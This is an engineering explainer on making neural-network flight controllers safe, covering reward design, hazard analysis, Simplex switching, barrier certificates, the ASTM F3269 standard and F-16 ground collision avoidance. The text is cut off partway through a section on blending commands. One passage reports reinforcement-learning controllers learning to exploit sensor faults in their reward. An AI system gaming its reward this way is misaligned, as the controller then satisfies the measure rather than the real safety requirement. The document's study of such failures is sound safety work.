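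### The simulator and the reward

Conventional designers also rely on imperfect models, but training favours any behaviour that works in the simulator, including behaviour that depends on the simulator's errors. On the drone's first flights, the learned controller oscillated so badly that Bøhn and colleagues had to halve its outputs to keep the aircraft airborne. Training with a delay of 100 milliseconds, ten times their estimate of the real delay, removed almost all the oscillation.

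The reward can be wrong even in a perfect simulator. Consider a cart on a frictionless track, with a motor that can accelerate it at up to 1 m/s² in either direction. The controller sends 50 commands a second, and the reward at each step is minus the distance to a target, in metres. Once the cart is at the target, a sensible controller sends zero and scores zero. Another controller alternates between full left and full right. Each complete cycle lasts $T = 0.04$ seconds, and with acceleration $A$ the cart moves either side of its average position by

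$$\frac{AT^2}{32} = \frac{1 \times 0.04^2}{32} = 0.00005 \text{ m}.$$

The second controller therefore loses at most 0.00005 points per step, probably too little to affect training, yet it reverses the motor at full power 180,000 times an hour. Suppose the designer now subtracts 0.01 times the change in command at each step. A full reversal changes the command by 2, so the penalty is 0.02 points, or 400 times the maximum tracking loss.

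Real training often produces such *bang-bang* commands, which jump between the two extremes. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) notes that these commands wear out actuators and perform worse in practice than in simulation. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Discovers a Novel Control Algorithm for Mitigating Flow-Induced Vibrations* (2026), an agent's motor commands ended up switching almost entirely between the extremes. The motors still rotated smoothly, so, as with the cart, someone watching only the motion would miss the switching.

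Sometimes extreme commands maximise the reward. *Unthrottling the Tanh Jacobian in SAC* (2026) describes a cart that must reach its target as quickly as possible, for which the best strategy is full thrust one way, then a single switch to full thrust the other way. But training can produce extreme commands even when gentler ones would earn more reward. In *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues trained agents on a simple tracking task in which the ideal command equals the error. The agents still learned nearly on-off commands, apparently because they developed this behaviour early in training and never unlearned it.

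Adding penalties to the reward doesn't always solve this. *How to Train your Quadrotor* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier racing-drone project whose five-part reward included penalties for sudden motor changes and for commands beyond the motors' limits. Control was smooth in simulation, but in flight the motor commands oscillated rapidly and the motors overheated. Only one of dozens of trained agents was controllable on the real drone. Mysore and colleagues suspect the reward was too closely tuned to the simulator. With a simpler reward and more realistic training signals, they cut the peak oscillation frequency from 330 Hz to 130 Hz and kept the tracking error low.

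Their other approach was to penalise rough commands directly in the training objective, outside the reward. One term penalises differences between successive commands, and another penalises different commands for similar states. On the drone, this cut power consumption by almost 80%. Bøhn and colleagues used the same terms, but their network's commands were still rougher than a conventional controller's, by 2% in roll and 44% in pitch on the same smoothness measure. Gusts may explain some of that difference.

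A reward can also penalise correct behaviour. In a crosswind, an aircraft may have to point its nose away from its direction of travel to stay on its path. *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore scores the direction of travel instead of the direction of the nose.

If the reward depends on a sensor, the controller may learn to exploit the sensor's faults. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) builds such faults into simulated robots, for example a speed sensor that reads too high near the ground. In a robot-arm task, a standard algorithm consistently found the exploit once a training episode placed the target where it worked. Engineers therefore need to check the finished controller against the written safety requirement, using measurements that were not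 used to calculate the reward.

### Keeping the same controller

Freezing the weights mostly restores the last assumption in the table. *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (2025) shows that when the weights are not frozen, aggressive learning during operation could drive a flight controller into bang-bang commands. Penalising changes in the command prevented this, and the control surfaces stayed within 6 degrees after about 15 seconds of training.

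Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that even a frozen network can behave slightly differently after it is moved from the training computer to the flight computer. Retraining is a bigger change because it can alter every weight in the network, whereas editing the height gain of the altitude hold leaves the other three gains the same.

### Are conventional controllers any better?

Conventional controllers don't have complete specifications either. Engineers choose some gains by trial and error, and the standard margins come largely from rules of thumb. *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* (Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler, 2024) adds that a loop with large gain and phase margins can still go unstable after a tiny simultaneous change in gain and phase. This is a fair criticism of the standard margins. But an engineer can work out what each gain does in a controller with four, even in untested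 conditions. The F-15 researchers could do something similar with 23 weights, though it would be far harder with tens of thousands.

Engineers can also linearise a network around one flight condition. Bøhn and colleagues changed one input at a time in level flight and compared the network's response with that of ArduPlane, a widely used conventional autopilot. The network responded about three times as strongly to pitch error and seven times as strongly to pitch rate, which fits with its steadier pitch in flight. They also found that ArduPlane scales its commands with airspeed, because control surfaces are more effective at higher speeds, but the network had not learned to do so. This kind of analysis is good at finding faults, but it can't rule them out at other flight conditions. Even in level flight, a linear approximation fitted the network's response to accumulated error badly, and the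 network's memory of earlier measurements also complicated the analysis.

Training with a stability certificate gives the strongest assurance. Junnarkar and colleagues guarantee a *disk margin*, which covers simultaneous changes in gain and phase. After each training step, they try to prove that the network still has this margin. If they can't, they replace it with a nearby network for which they can. They tested this on a simulated flexible rod on a cart, with a maximum reward of 4,000. Unconstrained networks scored about 3,000, the network with the guaranteed margin scored 2,250, and a linear controller with the same guarantee scored 1,500.

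So a network can be worth using even when the guarantee is mandatory. However, this guarantee implies margins of only 3 decibels and 20 degrees, half or less of what the aviation standard requires. Blanken and colleagues' test pilots encountered objectionable oscillations at a phase margin of about 20 degrees. The proof also models the rod as rigid, so engineers would have to show separately that the real rod's flexing stays within the permitted error.

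Other designs add a learned part to a conventional controller that already stabilises the plant. *Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees* (2025) proves that the tracking error of such a combination stays bounded. *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control* analyses how much learning error the conventional part of its F-18 recovery controller can tolerate, given that part's gain and the size of the disturbances. These results depend on the assumed limits on disturbances and model errors. They also cover only stability, so they don't show that an aircraft will avoid hitting another one.

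### From hazards to requirements: the Have Leash study

Hazard analysis starts with the harm and works back to the design. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) applies it to "Have Leash", a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network steers a wingman aircraft into formation with a piloted lead. The wingman would be a Learjet or an X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, both of which can host experimental controllers. A *safety filter* would change unsafe commands only as much as needed to prevent collisions and keep the aircraft inside the permitted airspace. A separate monitor would give control to a safety pilot if quantities such as airspeed or load went outside their limits, and the pilot could also take over at any time.

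The analysis begins with five unacceptable losses: death or injury, damage to property on the ground, damage to the aircraft, entry into prohibited airspace, and failure to achieve the mission's goals. Mission failure is included partly because a crew that returns without data has to repeat the test and its risks. The researchers then identify six hazards that could lead to these losses, such as flying too close to another aircraft, losing control, or manoeuvring violently enough to injure the pilot.

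Next, they draw a diagram of the signals between the components. For each signal they ask what would happen if it came at the wrong time, came when it shouldn't, didn't come at all, or lasted too long or too short a time. Any dangerous case is an *unsafe control action*. They then look for possible causes and write a requirement to deal with each, as in these examples:

| Unsafe control action | Possible cause | Requirement |
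|---|---|---|
| The network's command would cause a collision or leave the airspace | Training ignored the safety limits | Train with penalties for unsafe behaviour, with the filter active, or both |
| The network sends no command | A fault in the network component | Send a default value and alert the pilot |
| The network's command comes early or late | The components are out of step | Synchronise them, for example to one clock |
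| The filter sends an unsafe command | The aircraft is outside the conditions the filter covers | Make the filter work everywhere the monitor allows the aircraft to fly |
| The pilot takes over when the network is safe | The pilot doesn't know the system's limits | Brief the limits before every test |

A lost assumption leads to a design decision. The reward may leave out a safety limit, so the requirements specify what training must penalise. The filter has to work throughout the envelope because nobody can show how the network behaves across all of it.

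Hobbs and colleagues also define *soft safety constraints*, which the filter doesn't enforce. For example, the wingman should approach at less than 10 feet per second when it is 100 to 300 feet from the lead. It should also stay at least 50 feet from the path the lead flew in the last 60 seconds, to avoid the lead's jet wash. Crossing the wash quickly may be harmless, but staying in it could cause a loss of control. The network learns these constraints through penalties in training, and the safety pilot watches for violations. Using penalties here seems sensible, since a person has time to correct most of these mistakes and the filter handles collisions separately.

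Some of the requirements are too vague to test, such as one for a signal "as reliable as possible". The study leaves the acceptable rates of missed and unnecessary interventions to the design stage, and describes the requirements as early work. It also reports no flights, so it can't show whether the analysis missed anything important.

### Choosing the first role

The network's position in the loop largely determines how quickly a mistake becomes dangerous. An advisory network is the easiest place to start because a person decides whether to act on its output. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an advisory network from the avionics company Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins and the US regulator deliberately chose a low-risk function, at level D on aviation's scale from A (strictest) to E, and agreed on what evidence it would need. However, the pilot protects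 against the network's mistakes only if the pilot sometimes rejects a recommendation. An advisory network also provides little evidence about fast feedback control.

A network in the *outer loop* sets a target such as a pitch angle, and a conventional *inner loop* moves the control surfaces to reach it. The inner loop keeps its calculated margins, and most of the network's mistakes develop slowly enough for a monitor to respond. The drone instead had a learned inner loop, which commanded the wing surfaces 50 times a second. It held slightly wrong angles, but the conventional guidance loop outside it compensated, and the drone completed its route. An outer loop can correct a slow error like that but is generally too slow to stop a fast oscillation. The F-15's simulated hardover, which the first monitor detected too late, is a good reason not to begin with the inner loop of a piloted aircraft.

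Engineers can then set authority limits by calculating the harm that the worst permitted command could do. Suppose the learned altitude hold works in the outer loop of an aircraft flying at 100 metres per second, and can shift the target pitch angle by at most 2 degrees. From $\dot h \approx U_0\theta - w$, with $w$ small, the worst change in climb rate is about 3.5 metres per second. If the fallback takes ten seconds to respond, the aircraft loses about 35 metres, plus any height lost during recovery, which is well within the margin at a test height of 1,000 metres. A 2-degree limit on the elevator itself would be harder to assess, because the resulting pitch angle also depends on the aircraft's speed, balance and damping.

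## Designing a backup controller and the rule for switching to it

The altitude calculation assumed that the fallback would respond within ten seconds and that the backup controller could then recover the aircraft. Engineers have to design for both, and they usually start from the *Simplex architecture*. According to *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, Seto and colleagues named the architecture in 1998 and Lui Sha used it in an aerospace setting in 2001. Sha described the idea as "using simplicity to control complexity". More recently, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues proposed it in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) as the last line of protection for vehicles and robots that use large AI models.

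A Simplex system repeats these steps in every control cycle:

1. The sensors measure the state of the plant.
2. The learned controller computes a command, and the backup controller computes its own.
3. The safety monitor works out which states the plant could reach by the end of the cycle if it followed the learned controller's command.
4. If the backup could still keep the plant safe from every one of those states, the switch passes on the learned controller's command. Otherwise it passes on the backup's.

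The *recoverable set* is the set of states from which the backup can keep the plant within its safety limits. It is smaller than the set of states that are within those limits now. In their tutorial on run time assurance, Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can stop it in time.

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define the recoverable set $R$ as the largest set that contains no unsafe state and satisfies

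$$x \in R \;\Rightarrow\; f(x, u_b(x)) \in R,$$

where $x$ is the state, $u_b(x)$ the backup's command and $f$ the state one cycle later. The monitor must switch whenever the learned controller's command $u$ would make $f(x,u)$ fall outside $R$. If the plant starts in $R$, it stays there, because in each cycle either the learned command keeps it in $R$ or the backup does. The argument needs no model of the network, but it does depend on $f$ being right.

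### When to brake

Suppose a vehicle is heading for a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s. The backup controller brakes at 4 m/s², and the brakes take effect 0.3 seconds after the switch. The vehicle needs

$$0.3 \times 20 + \frac{20^2}{2 \times 4} = 6 + 50 = 56 \text{ m}$$

to stop. But a monitor that allows the learned controller to carry on until the gap is 56 metres will switch too late, because the vehicle keeps moving until the next check. Say a cycle lasts 0.1 seconds and the learned controller can accelerate at up to 3 m/s². In one more cycle the vehicle could cover 2.0 metres and reach 20.3 m/s, and from that speed it needs another 57.6 metres to stop. So at 20 m/s the monitor has to switch if the gap is less than about 59.6 metres.

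This assumes the vehicle holds its speed during the 0.3-second delay. If it keeps accelerating until the brakes take effect, it needs 64.4 metres.

An error in the braking figure matters much more. If the road is wet and the vehicle brakes at only 3 m/s², the safe switching distance is about 77 metres. A monitor set to 59.6 metres could let the vehicle hit the obstacle at about 10 m/s, even though the monitor, the switch and the backup all worked as designed. Engineers can protect against this by assuming the worst braking they expect, but on a dry road the backup will then take control 17 metres earlier than necessary.

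### Finding the recoverable set

An aircraft with a dozen or more state variables usually has no simple formula like the one in the braking example. Engineers have three main ways to manage without one.

*Reachability analysis* computes all the states the plant could reach under a range of commands and disturbances. Engineers can do this in advance over a grid of states and store the result, so the monitor has little to compute in operation. But the grid becomes unmanageably large when there are many state variables, as it did for Henzinger and colleagues' safety certificates. It takes less computation to find the reachable states for a single cycle during operation and test whether any lies outside a recoverable set found by other means.

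A *barrier certificate* is a safety certificate $h$ that is negative for every unsafe state and, once positive, stays positive under the backup controller. If the braking delay is left out, the vehicle has a simple one:

$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{8},$$

where $d$ is the gap and $v$ the speed. This is the distance that would be left over after an emergency stop. Under full braking, $h$ stays constant because the gap and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate.

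Damare, Roy and colleagues, in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, derive the switching rule directly from the certificate. They predict its value one cycle of length $\eta$ ahead with a Taylor expansion,

$$\hat h = h + \eta\,\dot h + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\ddot h + \dots,$$

subtract an upper bound on the prediction error, and switch if the result is zero or less. They also switch if any variable could leave its permitted range during the cycle, since the error bound would no longer apply. For the vehicle at 20 m/s, accelerating at 3 m/s² makes $h$ fall by 35 metres per second, or 3.5 metres per cycle, and the next term adds 0.03 metres. The effect of higher speed during the braking delay adds another 0.09, which gives the 3.6-metre difference between 56 and 59.6.

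The monitor only evaluates a formula, but someone has to find the certificate first. One automated search method works only if the equations of motion are polynomial. Another trains a small neural network as a candidate certificate, then uses an optimisation program to prove it valid or find a counterexample. Certificates also tend to exclude some recoverable states. In one of Hobbs and colleagues' examples, a mass on a damped spring, the certified region covers about 69% of the permitted states, although a larger region is safe.

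The third way is to *simulate the backup forward* from the current state during operation. If the simulated plant stays within its limits and ends somewhere it can remain safely, the current state is recoverable. That end state might be a standstill for a car, a clear holding circle for an aeroplane, or a safe orbit for a spacecraft. The monitor needs only one simulated path instead of a map of the whole recoverable set, and it can account for terrain or traffic not known in advance. But errors in the model and the measurements matter more as the simulation gets longer. The simulation also checks the limits only at discrete moments, so it could miss a brief violation between them.

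Engineers can combine these methods by proving a small region safe in advance, then simulating only far enough to show that the backup controller reaches that region. A larger proven region allows a shorter simulation.

### A switch on a simulated microgrid

Damare and colleagues tested their certificate on a simulated microgrid, a small power network with solar panels, a battery and a diesel generator. A neural network controlled the voltage from the solar panels. The backup was a droop controller, a simple proportional controller common in power systems. The voltage had to stay within 3% of 480 volts, and each control cycle lasted 3.2 milliseconds.

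One experiment tested whether the monitor would intervene too early by replacing the network with a dummy controller that kept raising the voltage. Over 100 runs, the monitor switched to the backup after 127.4 cycles on average, and without the switch the voltage would have passed the limit after 130.2. The backup took over about nine milliseconds before a violation, which leaves the learned controller nearly all of the permitted range.

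In ordinary operation, the network brought the voltage close to its target in 84 milliseconds on average, compared with 116 for the droop controller, and never triggered the switch in 100 runs. The researchers then searched for small changes to the network's input that would make it fail. Starting from 100,000 states, they found five such changes. In all five, the network broke the voltage limit when run alone, but the switch prevented this.

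The safety claim rests mainly on the proof. The five test cases mostly check that the software implements it, and would be weak evidence on their own. The proof assumes an exact, noise-free model and a battery that doesn't switch between charging and discharging during a run. A later paper, *A Barrier Certificate-Based Simplex Architecture for Systems With Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics*, relaxes both assumptions. It covers plants that change mode and approximate models whose error has a known bound.

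### Giving control back

In the original Simplex design, the learned controller stayed off after a switch until a person re-enabled it. This is cautious, but one brief intervention can end the mission. At the other extreme, the monitor can return control to the learned controller as soon as the danger test is no longer triggered. The plant may then alternate rapidly between the two controllers at the edge of the recoverable set, which wears out actuators and makes the ride rough.

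Phan and colleagues prevent rapid switching between the controllers by requiring more room to return control to the network than to take it away. Their simulated rover drives among obstacles at up to 0.8 m/s. At full speed, the backup takes over if the next step would bring the rover within 0.41 metres of an obstacle, which allows 0.2 metres for braking, 0.2 metres of clearance and 0.01 metres for blind spots between sensors. The network regains control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away, which guarantees several steps before another switch. Where distance is a poor basis for returning control, the monitor can instead simulate the network driving for a while and return control only if this would not trigger another switch.

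In theory, the return rule can't make the plant unsafe, because the switching rule applies again from the first cycle after the return. On real equipment, though, the handover itself can cause a fallback to fail.

Neural Simplex also uses the time under backup control to retrain the network. The network keeps computing commands, which are not applied to the plant, and a simulator predicts the state each one would have produced. Commands that would have taken the plant out of the recoverable set incur a large penalty. For the rover, the penalty was 20,000 points, compared with a reward of 10,000 for reaching the target.

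The backup took over in 456 of 10,000 simulated journeys and was in control for about 71,000 time steps, each of which produced one training update. Phan and colleagues tested the network without the backup from 1,000 starting points, both before and after retraining it on these updates. The number of runs that reached the target rose from 865 to 970, and the number with an unrecoverable move fell from 100 to 8. Three million more steps of the original training helped less, presumably because the 71,000 updates came from situations the rover actually encountered.

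In their pendulum experiments, when the training program replaced each unrecoverable command with the backup's command and trained the network on that, the finished network made an unrecoverable move in all 1,000 test runs, but when the program penalised the network's own bad command instead, the finished network made none. This suggests that training should at least include penalties in a project like Have Leash, whose requirements left the choice open.

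Retraining the learned controller during operation makes earlier test results out of date. The switch still enforces the limits built into the recoverable set, but not other requirements, such as a smooth ride or low actuator wear.

### Rescue the plant or finish the job

Some backup controllers can only prevent the immediate harm. In Phan and colleagues' other main example, a simulated artificial pancreas, the network controls a diabetic patient's insulin and the backup switches the pump off. The controller cannot remove insulin from the body, so the monitor has to act before blood sugar falls too low. The researchers deliberately undertrained the network, and 250 of the first 400 runs triggered the backup. After that, retraining eliminated the interventions. But the recoverable set covers only low blood sugar. If the pump stayed off long enough, blood sugar would rise too high, so somebody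 or something has to resume treatment.

Nagarajan and colleagues describe the fallback in ALAADy, the German Aerospace Center's study of low-altitude cargo drones. If the aircraft crosses the boundary of its permitted area, the fallback abandons the delivery and terminates the flight so that the aircraft can't reach a populated area and endanger people on the ground.

The microgrid's droop controller, by contrast, can regulate the voltage indefinitely, though more slowly than the neural network. The four-gain altitude hold could do the same for an aircraft.

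How early the monitor can switch to the backup depends partly on whether the backup can finish the job. If it can, an unnecessary switch reduces performance somewhat, and engineers can set generous margins. If it can only stop the vehicle or end the flight, each false alarm is disruptive, and engineers are under pressure to set the threshold close to the limit, where modelling errors are most dangerous. However, a backup that only brings the system to safety is usually simpler to verify. It also doesn't have to perform well if the learned controller will soon regain control.

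A two-stage arrangement provides some of both advantages. In one of the examples behind the ASTM standard described below, a machine-learning autopilot has an automatic backup that handles most problems. The pilot handles the rest, and can disconnect the autopilot or take the controls directly.

### A backup that nobody has verified

Sometimes the best available backup is itself too complex to verify in advance. It may be another neural network, or a controller that solves an optimisation problem in every cycle and occasionally gets a bad answer. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, show how to use such a backup anyway, by checking each of its plans before relying on it:

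1. The learned controller puts out a command.
2. The backup adds a sequence of further commands meant to leave the plant permanently safe.
3. The monitor simulates the whole plan. If the plan is safe, the monitor stores it and carries out its first command.
4. If the plan is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the monitor continues with the last plan it stored.

For the vehicle, a plan could be "accelerate for 0.1 seconds, then brake to a halt". If the gap is long enough for the whole plan, the vehicle accelerates. Otherwise, it carries out the rest of the previous plan, which is to brake. The learned controller regains control as soon as one of its commands begins an acceptable plan.

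Mehmood and colleagues prove that this design keeps the plant safe whatever the two controllers do, as long as the system starts with a safe plan and the monitor's check is correct. Safety therefore depends on the monitor and its model of the plant, rather than on the backup controller as in Simplex.

They tested the idea on simulated F-16s that start evenly spaced around a circle and fly towards the opposite side. The backup used neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its original lookup table took up hundreds of gigabytes, so other researchers had compressed it into networks and lost some accuracy. Mehmood and colleagues also used the networks with more aircraft than the two that most earlier analysis had covered. They set a minimum separation of 1,500 feet, well above the 500 feet that counts as a near mid-air collision. The closest approaches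 were:

| Aircraft | Neural networks alone | Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

The four-aircraft result also favours the new design, because the networks alone kept everyone safe by sending them on unnecessarily wide detours.

The 15 aircraft cleared the limit by only six inches, and the monitor checked their plans without allowing for wind or sensor error. The researchers did allow for such errors with a group of seven simple robots, and computing all the possible positions took about two milliseconds. Aircraft are much harder to simulate. The laptop ran the F-16 model about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, but this drops to less than four times for 15 aircraft on one processor. In the two seconds between decisions, it could therefore simulate only about seven seconds of flight,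 and the aircraft need nearly a minute to reach the middle of the circle. Without more computing power, a large group might spend much of its time on stored plans. The group would still be safe in the model, but the learned controller would contribute little.

### The ASTM standard and where it came from

The standards organisation ASTM International turned this kind of architecture into an industry standard, F3269. The current version is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), or F3269-21. It is written mainly for unmanned aircraft, though parts may apply to piloted ones. A person can fill either the role of the controller under supervision or that of the backup. ASTM includes ground collision avoidance as an example, and the F-16's system shows what each component does:

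| ASTM's component | Purpose | On the F-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Does the main job without full assurance | The pilot |
| Input manager | Checks data before the other components use it | Checks for navigation and other subsystem failures |
| Safety monitor | Detects danger and selects a response | Compares the predicted recovery path with the terrain |
| Switch | Connects the selected controller | Gives the automatic recovery control of the aircraft |
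| Recovery function | Keeps the aircraft safe | Rolls the wings level and pulls up |

Under every rule in this section, a monitor with a wrong measurement can approve a fatal command. A separate input manager guards against this, but Simplex does not have one.

Nagarajan and colleagues, who worked on the revision, explain that one of its main requirements is *coverage*. At every speed, height and other condition where the complex function may operate, a monitor must be able to detect its misbehaviour and a recovery function must be able to deal with it. If either is missing, engineers have to build it or prohibit operation there. The learned controller may therefore operate only in conditions that the fallback can handle.

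The other requirement is that the monitor, the switch and the recovery function all meet development assurance level A if the learned controller's job is critical enough to require it, though the published standard leaves the level to a safety assessment. Either way, engineers still have to do the demanding verification work, but on components simple enough for it to succeed. This doesn't guarantee that a regulator will accept the result.

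Much of the standard grew out of the F-16 work. Hook and Skoog, in *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, trace it to research on ground collision avoidance for fighters that began in the mid-1980s. From 2012 NASA and its partners restructured the software to suit other aircraft, including small drones. They then added monitors for airspace boundaries and forced landings, and needed a way to choose when two monitors called for different manoeuvres. They developed the Expandable Variable-Autonomy Architecture, which ranks the consequences, putting human life first, then the vehicle, then the mission. According to Hook and Skoog, the US Federal Aviation Administration was enthusiastic, and ASTM set up a working group to capture the design. The first version of the standard came out in October 2017.

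Nagarajan and colleagues give more weight to the academic work that followed from Seto and Sha. The two accounts are compatible, because the basic switch is Simplex and the arrangement of several monitors draws a good deal on NASA's work.

### Ground collision avoidance on the F-16

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), in service since 2014, uses this kind of switch. It continually simulates the backup forward, predicting the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at 5 g, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. When the path, with a safety buffer, touches the terrain, the system carries out the manoeuvre. The backup only rescues the aircraft, so the system hands control back as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground.

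A single manoeuvre makes the system easier to verify. Pilots also learn to fly this manoeuvre themselves, which helped them trust the system. With more manoeuvres available, the system could wait until only one escape remained before acting. A related system for avoiding other aircraft chooses from nine manoeuvres, and some ground-avoidance designs for less agile aircraft choose from three or more.

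The designers of the aircraft collision-avoidance system ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to pilots' acceptance of the system. The recovery must not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow, or when a supporting subsystem has failed. The pilot can interrupt it, reduce its safety buffers for low flying, or turn it off. Each of these exceptions leaves the aircraft unprotected in some situations.

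To decide how late the system should act, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground at various angles and speeds and begin a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. From the results, they defined a nuisance activation as one that comes more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment, when the recovery manoeuvre would just scrape the ground. In the May 2016 incident, the F-16 was falling at more than 900 feet per second on average, so 1.5 seconds corresponds to roughly 1,400 feet. Unwanted activations could also lead to deaths indirectly, because one pilot told researchers that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

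On 2 December 2026 Lockheed Martin, which helped develop Auto GCAS, said the system had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. Hook and Skoog had earlier counted nine lives saved. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground, and the US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98% of such accidents. The F-35 also has it, and the US Navy is due to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

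These sources don't include a fleet-wide count of unwanted activations. The saves are good evidence that the system works when pilots need it, but they don't show how often it interrupts pilots who are in no danger, or whether the 1.5-second criterion has worked as intended in service.

A learned controller could also make such a system perform one recovery after another. A pilot who has just regained consciousness will try to stay away from the ground, but a network with frozen weights will give the same command again if it returns to the same situation.

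## Limiting or blending commands instead of switching

Engineers can avoid repeated recoveries by correcting the learned controller's command instead of replacing it. A safety filter, like the one in the Have Leash design, makes this correction between the controller and the plant, where the switch would otherwise sit. If a learned altitude hold keeps commanding a descent towards a height limit, the filter can level the aircraft off at the limit without disengaging the network.

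Switching is easier to reason about than filtering, but it is abrupt and can wear out actuators and interrupt onboard equipment, as Hobbs and colleagues point out. A filter is gentler but usually needs a better model, because choosing among all the available commands requires predicting the effect of each one, while switching only requires predicting how the plant behaves under the backup. The filter also has to intercept commands on their way to the actuators, which may be difficult on an existing aircraft.

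### Clamping the command

The simplest filter is a *clamp*, which cuts off any command beyond a fixed limit:

$$u = \max(u_{\min}, \min(u_{\max}, u_{\text{desired}})).$$

*Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control* applies a filter of this kind to its hybrid F-18 recovery controller. The calculation is a few lines of algebra and does not require solving an optimisation problem in flight.

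A clamp can also limit the plant's state, provided the state follows the command closely. Load factor, the g-force on the aircraft and pilot, is a good candidate. A common approximation is

$$\dot N_z = \frac{u_z - N_z}{\tau_z},$$

where $N_z$ is the load factor, $u_z$ the commanded load factor and $\tau_z$ a time lag. In this model $N_z$ approaches the command without ever passing it, so clamping the command at 4 g keeps the aircraft at or below 4 g.

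Altitude is different because an ordinary 1 g command will take the aircraft through a height limit if the nose is already pointing down. The filter therefore has to account for the flight path that the command will produce.

### Solving for the nearest safe command

The barrier certificates in the previous section describe states that are safe under one particular backup controller. A *control barrier function* $h$ is more flexible. It is positive inside a safe region and zero at the edge, and from every state in the region at least one available command must satisfy

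$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x)).$$

Here $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$, and $\alpha(h)$ is often a constant times $h$. The condition limits how fast the plant can approach the edge of the region. It lets $h$ fall quickly when the plant is far inside but not at all at the edge, so the plant can't leave.

For a plant of the form $\dot x = f(x) + g(x)u$, the filter solves this problem in every control cycle:

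$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_{u \in U} \|u - u_{\text{desired}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h \cdot f(x) + \nabla h \cdot g(x)\,u + \alpha(h(x)) \ge 0.$$

It finds the command closest to the learned controller's among those that the actuators can carry out (the set $U$) and that obey the speed limit. The speed-limit condition is linear in $u$, so this is a quadratic program, which computers solve quickly and reliably. Each extra safety limit adds one condition.

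The braking vehicle from the previous section, with the same $h = d - v^2/8$, shows the difference from a switch. If the vehicle accelerates at $a$, then $\dot h = -v(1 + a/4)$. With $\alpha(h) = h$ per second, the condition becomes

$$a \le 4\left(\frac{h}{v} - 1\right).$$

At 20 m/s this gives:

| Gap to the obstacle | Distance left after an emergency stop ($h$) | Highest acceleration allowed |
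|---|---|---|
| 85 m | 35 m | 3 m/s² (the vehicle's maximum) |
| 70 m | 20 m | 0 (hold speed) |
| 60 m | 10 m | −2 m/s² (half braking) |
| 50 m | 0 m | −4 m/s² (full braking) |

A switch would have allowed full acceleration until the last few metres and then braked as hard as possible. The filter intervenes much earlier but much more gently at first. Filters aren't always more permissive than switches, however. When Hobbs and colleagues simulated both on a similar problem, the safe regions were much alike, and the filters were slightly more conservative because of $\alpha$. A steeper $\alpha$ delays the intervention and makes it more abrupt. At five times the slope, the vehicle could accelerate fully until $h$ fell to 7 metres.

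Finding a suitable $h$ is the hard part. The gap alone does not work because its rate of change depends on speed and not directly on acceleration, so the choice of acceleration cannot affect whether the condition holds at that instant. The actuators also have to be strong enough. If a wet road limits braking to 3 m/s², then at 20 m/s the condition requires harder braking than the vehicle can manage once $h$ drops below 5 metres, and the quadratic program has no solution. Hobbs and colleagues recommend keeping a backup controller for this case and for when a disturbance pushes the plant outside the safe region.

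Engineers can allow for disturbances by requiring the condition to hold in the worst case. If the disturbances lie within a box and act linearly, the filter only has to check the corners. For two disturbances, such as a headwind and a crosswind, that means four conditions instead of one. But the filter then restricts the learned controller more than necessary on calm days.

For a complicated plant, the filter can define the safe region by simulating the backup controller forward in time, as a switch can. But the filter also needs the gradient, which describes how each point on the predicted path would shift if the current state changed slightly. For an aircraft model with eight state variables, this adds 64 quantities to the simulation.

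### Blending with a backup: the Guardrails method

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, avoid the gradient and the optimisation by mixing the desired command with a backup's. Their method, Guardrails, needs a safety function $h$ that is positive within the limits, such as the height above a floor. With several limits, $h$ is the smallest of the individual values, which presumably requires putting feet, seconds and g on comparable scales. In each cycle the filter does the following:

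1. It simulates the backup manoeuvre from the current state for $T$ seconds.
2. It evaluates $h$ along the whole predicted path and keeps the lowest value.
3. It evaluates a second function, $h_b$, at the end of the path. This is positive if the backup can keep the aircraft safe from there on.
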